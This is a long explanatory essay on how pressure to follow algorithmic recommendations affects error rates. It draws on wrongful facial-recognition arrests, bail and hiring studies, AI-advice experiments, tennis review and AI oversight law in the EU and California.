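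Lipps is suing the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports her allegation that Heck failed to disclose that the search had used the photo on the fake ID, not the surveillance footage. She also alleges that Fargo had no policy or training on facial recognition at the time, which would mean its detectives had no local rule to follow.

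Fargo's police department disputes that it relied on the software, saying it took "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before it sought charges. Its chief, Dave Zibolski, at first said the investigation contained no mistakes (Flag Family Media, *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*). In March 2026 he acknowledged errors and apologized to the community, though not to Lipps (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). By early December, the city had asked the court to dismiss her suit (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

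West Fargo police also had the search result and did not charge Lipps, so the result did not compel either department to charge her. The two departments were investigating different incidents, so they may have had different evidence. Fargo's detectives also did not act alone. According to FindLaw, a prosecutor requested the warrant, a judge found probable cause, and Lipps's attempt to contest her extradition lengthened her time in jail.

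### Do these cases show institutional pressure?

A detective with too many cases has a reason to stop at a match, because checking whether the suspect was in another state might take an afternoon he could spend on other work. His department may also judge him by his clearances, the crimes counted as solved. Under the FBI's counting rules, police can clear a crime by arresting a suspect, charging him and turning him over for prosecution, even if prosecutors later drop the case. A wrongful arrest can therefore improve the detective's figures, but the crime stays uncleared if he rules the suspect out.

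This is plausible, but none of the cases includes evidence of it. We don't know how many investigations these detectives were handling or whether anyone had given them a clearance target. The closest evidence is a remark by the judge in Gatlin's case, who thought the detective had been "over zealous" in trying to resolve the crime. But the detective may have been responding to pressure from his bosses, or he may have wanted to catch someone who beat a security guard.

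There is better evidence that detectives face few consequences for acting on a bad match. In 2025, a federal judge called Porcha Woodruff's arrest and detention "troubling" but dismissed her suit against the Detroit officer who had prepared the warrant, finding that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause (Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025)). Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, and Woodbridge, New Jersey, settled with Nijeer Parks for the same amount without admitting wrongdoing. By the time Kimberlee Williams learned what had happened, the three-year limit for suing had passed. The Osorio ruling may increase the consequences for officers if other courts follow it.

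Police chiefs tend to prefer a simpler explanation, that detectives failed to do their jobs. Detroit's chief, James White, blamed investigative lapses rather than the technology, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). This explanation is true but incomplete, and it accounts for most of the known facts. Steering a brain-injured witness toward a photo is bad police work regardless of what software produced it.

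But 15 of 23 departments had made uncorroborated arrests, so it is hard to blame a few careless individuals. Some departments also seem to have done little to put their rules into practice. Both Cleveland police employees involved in the Tolbert search testified that they had never been trained in facial recognition, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*.

Fargo police treated the Lipps case as a failure of supervision. Under a temporary directive described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), unit commanders must approve and track searches, and detectives may no longer use another local department's system. None of the directive's five requirements concerns workload.

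An unenforced rule makes a match easy to accept, but it doesn't put pressure on officers by making a match risky to reject. Some officers didn't need to be ordered to use facial recognition. In Austin and San Francisco, they even got around their cities' bans by asking neighboring agencies to run searches for them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of *Arrested by AI*.

The detectives may also have believed the match. The officer who questioned Kimberlee Williams told her, "It's very obvious it's you." If he meant it, he was not acting against his own judgement, unlike Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse. The lead detective in Gatlin's case agreed in court that his method was not a reliable way to identify a suspect, but that was years after the arrest, so his testimony doesn't show whether he had doubts at the time.

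On the present evidence, poor investigation and weak supervision explain these arrests better than institutional pressure does, though pressure could still explain some of them. A researcher could test this by comparing detectives in the same department who had similar cases and the same software but different caseloads. If the busier detectives made more arrests without corroborating the match, that would be the first real evidence that workload matters.

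### Why mistakes last longer in policing than in software

| | Software engineering | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the company and its customers | The person arrested, and the public if the culprit stays free |
| How soon an error shows | Often within minutes or hours | Often after weeks or months, if ever |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Engineers can often restore an earlier version | A court can dismiss charges but cannot give back the time in jail |

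A police department loses nothing while the wrong person is in jail that compares to the orders Amazon lost when its retail site failed, which gave the company an immediate reason to find the cause. According to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), Fargo's police did not know that Lipps had arrived in the local jail, and Zibolski said they could have resolved the matter sooner if someone had told them.

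The accused therefore have to do the checking. Osorio had to show that he had not been at the bank, and Lipps needed a lawyer to get her bank records to the authorities. Alonzo Sawyer, whom Maryland police arrested for an attack on a bus driver, was released after his wife drove 90 miles to confront a probation officer who had wrongly confirmed that he was the man in the pictures. Someone without records or a determined relative could wait much longer. Gatlin could not prove where he had been, because police first approached him eight months after the crime.

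Seven of the first eight people known to have been wrongly arrested on a match were Black. In federal tests in 2019, some software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Black and Asian people as it was to misidentify white men. Engineers who accept a bad suggestion from a coding tool may have to spend the night repairing the damage, which gives them a reason to be more careful next time. A detective may not have that reason, because he may never hear what became of the person he arrested.

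Lipps lost her home, her car and her dog while she was in jail, and dismissing the charges did not bring them back. Software failures can also be permanent if they delete data that nobody has copied, but a company that restores its website has at least fixed the original problem. When police arrest the wrong person, they may also stop looking for the right one. In Nijeer Parks's case, The Washington Post found no indication that anyone ever charged the man whose DNA and fingerprints matched those at the scene.

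## Does pressure to follow the system raise or lower error rates?

Pressure to follow a system changes only the decisions in which staff would otherwise have overridden it. Suppose staff handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a system's recommendations and, without pressure, would override it in 100. Because each case has only two possible answers, either the person or the system must be right when they disagree. If the organisation discourages overrides so strongly that nobody attempts one, it prevents an error in each case where the override would have been wrong and causes one in each of the others.

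| Overrides that would have been right | Errors removed | Errors added | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 fewer errors |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | None |
| 60 of 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 more errors |

If staff would override the system n times and be right in a share p of those cases, stopping every override changes the number of errors by n × (2p − 1).

You can't tell from the adherence rate whether pressure raises or lowers errors, because adherence rises from 90% to 100% in every row, whether the pressure prevents 20 errors or causes 20. You can't tell from the system's overall accuracy either. If staff are good at spotting the system's mistakes, a system that is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases could be wrong in all 100 of the cases they dispute.

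The break-even point is 50% only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a child welfare tool recommends leaving 100 families alone, but staff would investigate them anyway, and 40 of the families have a child in danger. Forbidding those investigations would spare 60 families a needless visit but leave 40 children without help, for a net reduction of 20 errors. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as a needless investigation, the overrides are worth keeping as long as staff are right more than one time in five.

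Pressure also rarely stops every override. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a bail judge, the penalty stops the overrides she is least sure about. Suppose staff make 100 overrides. They are confident about 50, of which 35 are right, and unsure about the other 50, of which 20 are right. Stopping all 100 would prevent 45 errors but add 55, a net increase of 10. A milder penalty that stopped only the unsure overrides would prevent 30 errors and add 20, a net reduction of 10.

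Pressure that screens out low-confidence overrides lowers error rates only if people tend to be more accurate when they are more confident. Some kinds of pressure, such as naviHealth's target for length of stay, apply no matter how confident the person is.

### Bail judges against an algorithm

To find out who is right in disputed bail cases, researchers need to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe.

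*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem in a study of a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to give bail judges a risk assessment. It defines misconduct as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

The researchers first separated a judge's skill from her strictness, because a judge who releases very few people will see little misconduct even if she chooses them badly. They compared each judge with a hypothetical policy that releases the same share of defendants, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to be stricter or more lenient will have the same misconduct rate as the hypothetical policy. If her rate is higher, the algorithm is better than she is at predicting which defendants will commit misconduct.

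Outcomes are still missing for the people whom the imaginary policy would release but judges jailed. To estimate them, the researchers relied on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which gives every judge a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 10% of those she releases commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 12% of those commit misconduct. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% suggests that 14% would commit misconduct if judges released every low-scoring defendant. A judge who released the same overall share of defendants as the algorithm would, and had a misconduct rate of 16%, would have done two points worse than the algorithm.

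This estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they fitted the trend in other ways, and when they stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated a range of possible outcomes for everyone else.

On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges could have reduced misconduct by choosing their overrides at random.

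Although the researchers counted only misconduct, the results cover both kinds of mistake, because the judge and the hypothetical policy release the same number of people. Each additional released defendant who commits misconduct therefore means that a harmless one is jailed in his place.

Pressure to follow the algorithm would probably have reduced errors for most of these judges, but it would have increased them for the best tenth. The court could not have used override rates to decide which judges to exempt, because Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. The two groups also had similar backgrounds, except that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

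The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to jail other defendants who looked low-risk, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as a failure to filter out noise. It could also be fear of blame, since such a case vividly reminds a judge how badly a release can turn out.

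In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail.

These judges already had a recommendation and often ignored it, and nobody varied the consequences they faced for doing so. The study therefore estimates whether the judge or the recommendation was right in the disputed cases, which is an input to the arithmetic, but not which overrides a penalty would have prevented. If a penalty had mostly deterred overrides by careful judges, who may worry more about consequences, misconduct could have risen even in this court.

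### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers face a similar problem with the applicants they reject. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had bought an online test that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). They encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it.

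The researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. The typical worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so early departures were expensive. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, which suggests that the ratings contained useful information.

A manager made an exception when she hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and she hires two greens and one yellow. She has hired the yellow applicant over three greens, which counts as three exceptions. The maximum is 15, which she would reach by hiring three yellows and none of the five greens. Her exception rate is therefore 3/15, or 20%. The average in the study was 22%, so managers disagreed with the test fairly often.

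Hoffman and colleagues could not observe how long an applicant would have stayed if the test rated them green but a manager rejected them. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes in their study, but Hoffman and colleagues instead compared managers who had similar applicants, which made such estimates unnecessary. If managers overruled the test only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who overruled it most should have ended up with the best workers. Instead, managers who overruled it more often hired people who left sooner, even compared with other managers at the same location.

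Some of the exceptions may still have been good decisions. The study measured only the net result of a manager's exceptions, so some excellent ones could have been outweighed by a larger number of poor ones. Managers who made many exceptions may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

Job offers are a harder problem because the data recorded only who was hired. A manager who offered jobs to every green applicant and was turned down would look as if she had overruled the test. If good applicants avoid a workplace, its workers probably leave quickly too, which could produce the same pattern even if no manager made a bad decision. The researchers ran several further comparisons to limit this problem, but they had no data on the offers.

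The researchers also found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. Exceptions did not appear to go with higher productivity among the roughly one quarter of workers whose output per hour the companies had recorded.

The hiring study gives an employer a reason to limit overrides, but not necessarily to punish all of them. Hoffman and colleagues cite later theoretical work by Alexander Frankel, who showed that in some conditions an employer does best by capping the number of overrides. A cap encourages a manager to save her overrides for the applicants she feels surest about. Like the mild penalty in the earlier example, a cap helps only if the managers who feel sure are usually right.

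### Work in which people know more than the system

Other research shows how much the answer depends on the work. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys recent experiments in economics, including two that point in opposite directions. In a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana, Awuah and colleagues found that full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading. Wang and colleagues found that people improved loan evaluations when they successfully corrected bad recommendations, particularly when they had plenty of information and could question the advice. (It would be odd if a successful correction did not help, so the interesting part is the conditions that made success more likely.)

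The evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. According to Angelova and colleagues, one study found that most departures from guidelines for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable medical justification. But another found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more about it. If so, a hospital that pressed every patient to follow those guidelines would put the most pressure on the people with the best reasons to depart from them.

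Overrides are more likely to be right when the person has relevant information that the system lacks, as Allegheny's call screeners did, and knows how to use it. The bail study suggests that having the information is not enough, since the weaker judges had it too.

### Freelancers with an evaluator watching

Experiments can test the effect of pressure more directly by varying it and counting errors. In Almog's experiment, for example, freelancers categorised pictures less accurately when an evaluator could see how often they took the AI's advice, because they took it less often.

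Almog's figures also give a rough estimate of how often each side was right when the workers and the AI disagreed. On their own, unwatched workers identified about 55% of the pictures, and the AI identified 85%. They disagreed on about 48 of every 100 pictures, and both could be wrong because there were 16 possible labels. These totals mean the AI must have been right on at least 32 of the 48 and the worker on no more than nine, so most refusals to switch were mistakes.

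A rule forcing everyone to accept the AI's answer would have raised accuracy to 85%, about six points above what workers achieved when they could choose freely and the evaluator could not see their use of AI. But about a quarter of those workers beat 85% by combining their own judgement with the AI's, and the rule would have lowered their accuracy. Like the bail study, the experiment suggests that following the AI strictly would improve the average decision but waste the ability of the best workers. When the evaluator could see their use of AI, the share of workers who beat 85% fell from 24.7% to 18.5%.

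Watched workers overrode the AI more often, but their additional overrides were no better than random ones. Almog took the unwatched workers' data and randomly reversed 14% of their switches to the AI's answer. In this simulation, the AI's help improved accuracy by 20.4 points, nearly the same as the 20.3 points that the watched workers gained. Watched workers also spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

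Workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they could choose a quality for the employer to praise in public feedback. When that feedback would also mention their use of AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. Telling workers that the evaluator had been assured they all had strong records did not change their behavior.

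Their fear had some basis. Almog rehired some of the workers and paid them to predict who would be most accurate in a second session. On average, they marked a colleague down slightly more for accepting three extra AI suggestions than for getting one picture wrong.

Almog's model of the decision shows why pressure in the opposite direction could also cause errors. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker who wants only to be accurate should switch to its answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. Suppose her employer's disapproval of AI feels as bad to her as a 10-point loss of accuracy. Her threshold for switching drops to 75%, and she keeps an answer she is only 80% sure of. If her employer instead rewards AI use by the same amount, her threshold rises to 95%, and she gives up an answer she is 90% sure of.

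In the model, any such pressure makes a worker less accurate, because she is assumed to be choosing perfectly already. Real workers may not be. Someone who underrates the AI and switches only below 70% would do better with some encouragement, as long as it did not push her far past 85%. To use pressure this way, an employer needs to know whether its staff rely on the AI too little or too much, which may vary from worker to worker.

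Colleagues can exert pressure too, but against using AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) found that some people would give up some of their own money to punish others for using AI at all. An employee could be in trouble with her manager for ignoring the company's AI assistant and with her colleagues for relying on it.

Paying people for results can also change how much they rely on a system, without telling them whose judgement to use. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on their own performance, or on beating others, than when it was fixed. Almog's freelancers also competed for a reward, but half of the evaluator's information was about how they had reached their answers.

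### Tennis umpires and electronic review

Staff can also feel pressure to agree with a system before they know its result. From 2006, professional tennis players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call with Hawk-Eye, which uses cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed. The result appeared on a big screen in the stadium, so the crowd saw when an official's call was wrong and was overruled.

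Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how Hawk-Eye review affected tennis officials' first calls. Tennis avoids the missing outcomes that make bail so difficult to study, because Hawk-Eye recorded where each ball landed whether or not anyone challenged the call. Its average error is 3.6 millimetres, so the researchers treated its readings as the truth. Hawk-Eye had also recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, which let the researchers compare 109 men's matches without review to 589 with it.

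The clearest change was that officials shifted from wrongly calling balls "out" towards wrongly calling them "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

The rules probably explain this. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. But if it reverses an "out" call, the official has wrongly stopped the rally, and the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it. The players may dispute that decision too. An official who is unsure can avoid this dispute by calling the ball in.

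Within 100 millimetres of the line, challenges corrected about 34% of the wrong "in" calls but only 22% of the wrong "out" calls. Officials still shifted toward wrong "in" calls, so they were not simply trying to avoid reversals. Presumably they found it less unpleasant to have those calls corrected.

Review did not make officials careless, which an employer might fear would happen if staff knew a machine would catch their mistakes. For all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be chance. For shots other than serves, it was 2.3 points lower, but that estimate is also uncertain. Serves travel much faster, so extra attention may not help as much with them.

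The comparison is weakened because tournaments did not adopt the system at random and nearly all of the matches without review came earlier. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift toward "in" calls was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance. But they found a similar pattern within matches. Officials were more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and less likely to do so after it reversed an "in" call, though the second effect was smaller. A senior official told the researchers that umpires had no instructions to make more "in" calls.

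Whether this change was an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Almog and colleagues calculated how much it would be worth paying for the review system. If all uncorrected mistakes are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, the officials' change in behavior raises that amount by about 32%. If an uncorrected wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected wrong "out" call, the change lowers it.

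A hospital or police force that counted only total errors could miss a shift like this from one kind of error to another. If review led child welfare staff to make 10 fewer needless investigations but miss 10 more children in danger, the total error rate would stay the same. Kentucky's judges likewise became more lenient after a change in the law that mainly altered the consequences they would face for a mistake, though nobody could check each of their decisions against a camera.

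Baseball may soon provide better evidence, because Major League Baseball introduced challenges to umpires' ball and strike calls in 2026. Almog and colleagues cite a study suggesting that umpires adjust their calls when they face more challenges from one side than the other.

### Accountable for what?

Research on accountability seems to give conflicting advice about whether pressure makes people check a machine's output. This may be because people are accountable for different things. Umpires are accountable for whether their calls are right, while a nurse who expects discipline only for a wrong override feels accountable only for mistakes made by disagreeing with the machine.

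*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment that shows how people behave without any pressure to follow the system. Eighty students monitored a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid that told them when to act. In 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed instruction six times and gave a wrong one six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

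Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. This is strong evidence of automation bias. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain the bias.

Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others, because the aid helped them on the 88 events it got right. If an employer had frightened them into ignoring the aid, they would have avoided its mistakes but made more errors overall. To improve on 88.67, they had to keep following the aid in most cases and check their gauges before acting.

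Accountability might encourage people to check the system's instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check an instruction, but no reason to agree or disagree with it for its own sake.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task, in which 52 students had to tell friends from enemies with help from an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if the researchers had made them accountable. The four groups would have had only about 13 students each if divided evenly, so the lack of a difference among accountable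 students is weak evidence.

Formal accountability made no significant difference to the professional pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little, while students in a laboratory have little at stake until someone tells them they will have to explain themselves. If so, the results from students may not carry over to nurses or detectives, who also have a lot at stake in their work.

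Accountability can also make people reject good advice. Irlenbusch cites a 2022 study by Allen and Choudhury, in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice because they felt more responsible for the consequences if it was wrong. An expert who will take the blame for a system she can't inspect has a good reason to be cautious, but her caution will raise the error rate if the system is better than she is.

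If a hospital held nurses like Beebe accountable for needless blood tests as well as missed sepsis, it would be asking them to judge each alert correctly. But it would have to notice the needless tests, and hospitals have much less reason to investigate those than missed sepsis.

### When people have to follow the system

Hardly any of these experiments pressured people to follow a system. The main exception was at the Chinese education company, which made some of its sales staff accept an algorithm's choice of teacher. This had no detectable effect on sales.

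Holstein and colleagues discouraged people from using the AI by paying them to solve picture tasks without it, and accuracy hardly changed. The order to send 200 queries a month pushed staff toward an AI tool, but nobody recorded whether their decisions were right.

Requiring people to follow a system in every case is also a different kind of pressure from making it risky to disagree. Workers who expect a penalty for overriding a recommendation can still choose when to do so, unlike a sales worker who has to follow every one. The overrides they still make may be their best ones or just the easiest to defend. None of the experiments below penalised people for overriding a recommendation or varied how long they had to decide, so they don't show how a nurse or case manager would respond to those pressures.

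| Study | Pressure varied | Effect on adherence | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almog | An evaluator could see how often freelancers switched to the AI's answer | Switches fell from 30.5% to 26.2% of pictures | Rose from 20.9% to 23.6% |
| Holstein and colleagues | A flat bonus for solving a picture oneself | Acceptance fell from 50.5% to 13.0% | Rose from 35.7% to 36.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Sales staff had to use the algorithm or could choose | Complete, because staff had no alternative | No detectable difference in sales |
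| Almog and colleagues | Players could have wrong calls publicly reversed | Does not apply, because officials called first | More wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls near the line, with no clear change overall |
| Mosier and colleagues | Researchers made some pilots formally accountable | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* | Researchers made some students accountable | Unclear | The less reliable aid no longer led to more errors |

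## What makes it easier for staff to disagree, and does it help?

Each remedy reduces a different deterrent to overriding the system. If the system gives no recommendation, nobody can blame staff for going against it. Requiring the same paperwork whether staff accept or override a recommendation removes the extra work of an override, while audits and better performance measures change which mistakes count against staff. Laws can forbid employers from punishing staff for overrides. Any of these remedies could also encourage bad overrides.

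### Withholding a recommendation when the system is unsure

In the bail example, the judge jails a defendant she would rather release, because she fears the penalty for overriding the tool. She would have released him if the tool had made no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that a tool should sometimes make no recommendation, particularly in close cases, where its advice is least useful and the penalty most affects the decision.

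Adding a "don't know" answer to a tool that otherwise recommends only jail or release gives the judge more information, because she learns when a case is close. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a designer can always use this third answer to get decisions at least as good as the judge's or the tool's alone, provided that nobody penalises the judge in the "don't know" cases.

Withholding the tool's advice has a bigger downside when staff would otherwise see a detailed risk score. In another of the paper's examples, the judge and the tool have equally useful information, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a score above 50% amounts to a recommendation to jail. Suppose the judge faces a penalty if she releases someone against that recommendation and it turns out badly, and the penalty is twice the ordinary loss from that mistake. She will then jail everyone who scores above 50%, however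 reassuring they seem in court. By the model's formulas, hiding all scores between about 40% and 60% would remove about two-thirds of the harm the penalty does, even after accounting for the lost information. With no penalty, hiding scores could only make her decisions worse.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested the effect of withholding an algorithm's advice from 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about fictional applicants. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. Using either fact alone perfectly would give the right answer 76% of the time.

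| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess about every applicant | 76.2% |
| The same, but withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice aimed at the applicants people find hard to judge | 81.6% |
| The same, but withheld for two of the five personality types | 80.1% |

Withholding some recommendations worked better than ordinary advice, but the most successful algorithm always gave a recommendation. Every applicant for an engineering job was good, and participants could see that, so this algorithm was designed to give the best advice about the other applicants, without regard to engineers. Some of its advice about engineers was wrong, but participants often corrected it. They departed from 25.6% of its recommendations, compared with 19.7% of the ordinary algorithm's, so an employer that chose between the two by how often participants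 followed them would have chosen the less successful one.

This experiment shows that withholding can help people combine their own knowledge with an algorithm's output. Nobody in it faced a penalty for disagreeing, so it doesn't show whether withholding relieves fear of blame.

Withholding AI advice on some decisions can also make people more willing to follow the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen earlier decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

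People who rated themselves as financially expert switched to the AI's choice in 53.3% of those final answers if it had previously withheld advice, compared with 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else switched slightly less often after the AI had withheld advice (68.1% against 73.4%), though that difference could be chance.

All the advice in this study was sound, so the experts gained by accepting more of it. In a hospital, the same effect could lead senior nurses to accept more false alerts. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because on those two earlier decisions the AI often told the comparison group to swap one good option for another, which may have annoyed the experts.

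### Asking for reasons when staff accept as well as when they reject

Officials who use the UK Home Office's immigration tool reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. If they had to explain both, agreeing would no longer save them time, and reviewers would have a record of why they agreed.

If each explanation took three minutes, an official who received 100 recommendations a day and rejected 20 would need one hour to explain only her rejections, but five hours to explain every decision. She would then probably start pasting in the same sentence each time.

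The department could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, and only after she has decided, so that she can't avoid the request by accepting. That would take half an hour a day, less than she spends now, and a rejection would take no more work than an acceptance. The form would have to rule out "the tool recommended it" as a reason, or accepting would become the easy option again.

The accountability experiments offer only indirect and mixed support, since being accountable helped students but had no significant effect on professional pilots. Equal paperwork also doesn't change how blame is assigned, so an official who expects trouble only when a rejection goes wrong still has a reason to accept.

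### Auditing a random sample of accepted outputs

Organisations tend to investigate bad outcomes, especially after an override, so mistakes that staff make by following the system can go unnoticed. A random audit of outputs that staff accepted would find some of these mistakes.

Checking a random sample of accepted outputs would also give a better estimate of the error rate than complaints do. The few naviHealth patients who appealed, for example, were probably not typical of the rest. If reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen outputs and found eight wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 4% and 15%.

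Using audits to punish careless acceptance would be difficult. In the bail example, raising the judge's limit from 10% back to 20% would require an expected penalty of 1.25 for each needless jailing on the tool's advice. If auditors checked one case in ten, they would have to impose a penalty of 12.5 for each one they found, which is more than the 9 she suffers for a bad release. They would also rarely be able to tell that a jailing was needless.

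Audits may do more good by reducing the penalty for wrongly overriding the tool. A manager who regularly sees mistakes that staff made by following the tool has less reason to treat a wrong override as worse.

Hindsight can bias a review. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people who evaluate a judge's reasoning often know more about the outcome than the judge did, which may affect their view even if they try to ignore it. An auditor checking whether a worker was careful should see the file as it was when the worker made the decision, without the outcome. An auditor checking whether the decision was right may need the outcome but should not see the system's recommendation, because auditors can have automation bias too.

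### Judging staff on results

A manager who judges staff by results doesn't need to count their queries or how often they agree with the tool. This removes the incentive that led staff at the Chinese medical-device company to pad their queries, and the reward for agreeing with a recommendation that looks wrong.

A worker's results depend partly on luck. Someone who decides 50 cases and has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong will usually make between two and nine mistakes. A manager could easily promote one such worker and discipline another, though they are equally good. Pooling the results of a whole team reduces this problem.

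Measuring only visible mistakes is worse. If a court evaluated judges only by the crimes of people they released, the judges would have a reason to jail more people, whatever the tool recommended.

Having more at stake may not make people more willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which AI advice reduced how often they said "I don't know" by about 33 percentage points. Higher stakes made no detectable difference to that reduction, but accuracy fell less, by about 13 points with higher stakes and 20 without.

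### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act treats AI in areas such as job screening, credit scoring and biometrics as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, also lists duties to tell individuals about AI use and to inform or consult workers.

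These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes human oversight among the postponed obligations. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to the law firm VdA. A sepsis alert that counts as part of a medical device would probably fall into the later group.

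The Act should make it harder for an organisation to have someone oversee a system without giving them the power to reject its output. But neither article expressly forbids employers from counting overrides against staff. A worker could argue that people who expect to be punished for an override don't really have the "authority" that Article 26 requires, though courts cannot test this argument until the duties apply.

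### Protecting health workers in the United States

In 2026, California's legislature passed AB 2575, which would have more directly protected staff who override AI tools. According to CalMatters, it would have barred employers from retaliating against patient-care workers for using their professional judgment and let those workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30.

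Newsom objected that the bill would require the Labor Commissioner to decide clinical questions beyond that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). A spokesman for the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

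These objections are hard to satisfy together. A law that protected every override would protect careless ones, but if it protected only overrides that met the standard of care, someone would have to judge them. Newsom thought the Labor Commissioner was the wrong person to do that. A panel of clinicians might be a better choice.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. It requires health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Hospital Association had opposed an earlier version that required hospitals to "ensure" independent judgment, arguing that this would make them responsible for something their clinicians control. The association became neutral after the legislature amended the bill.

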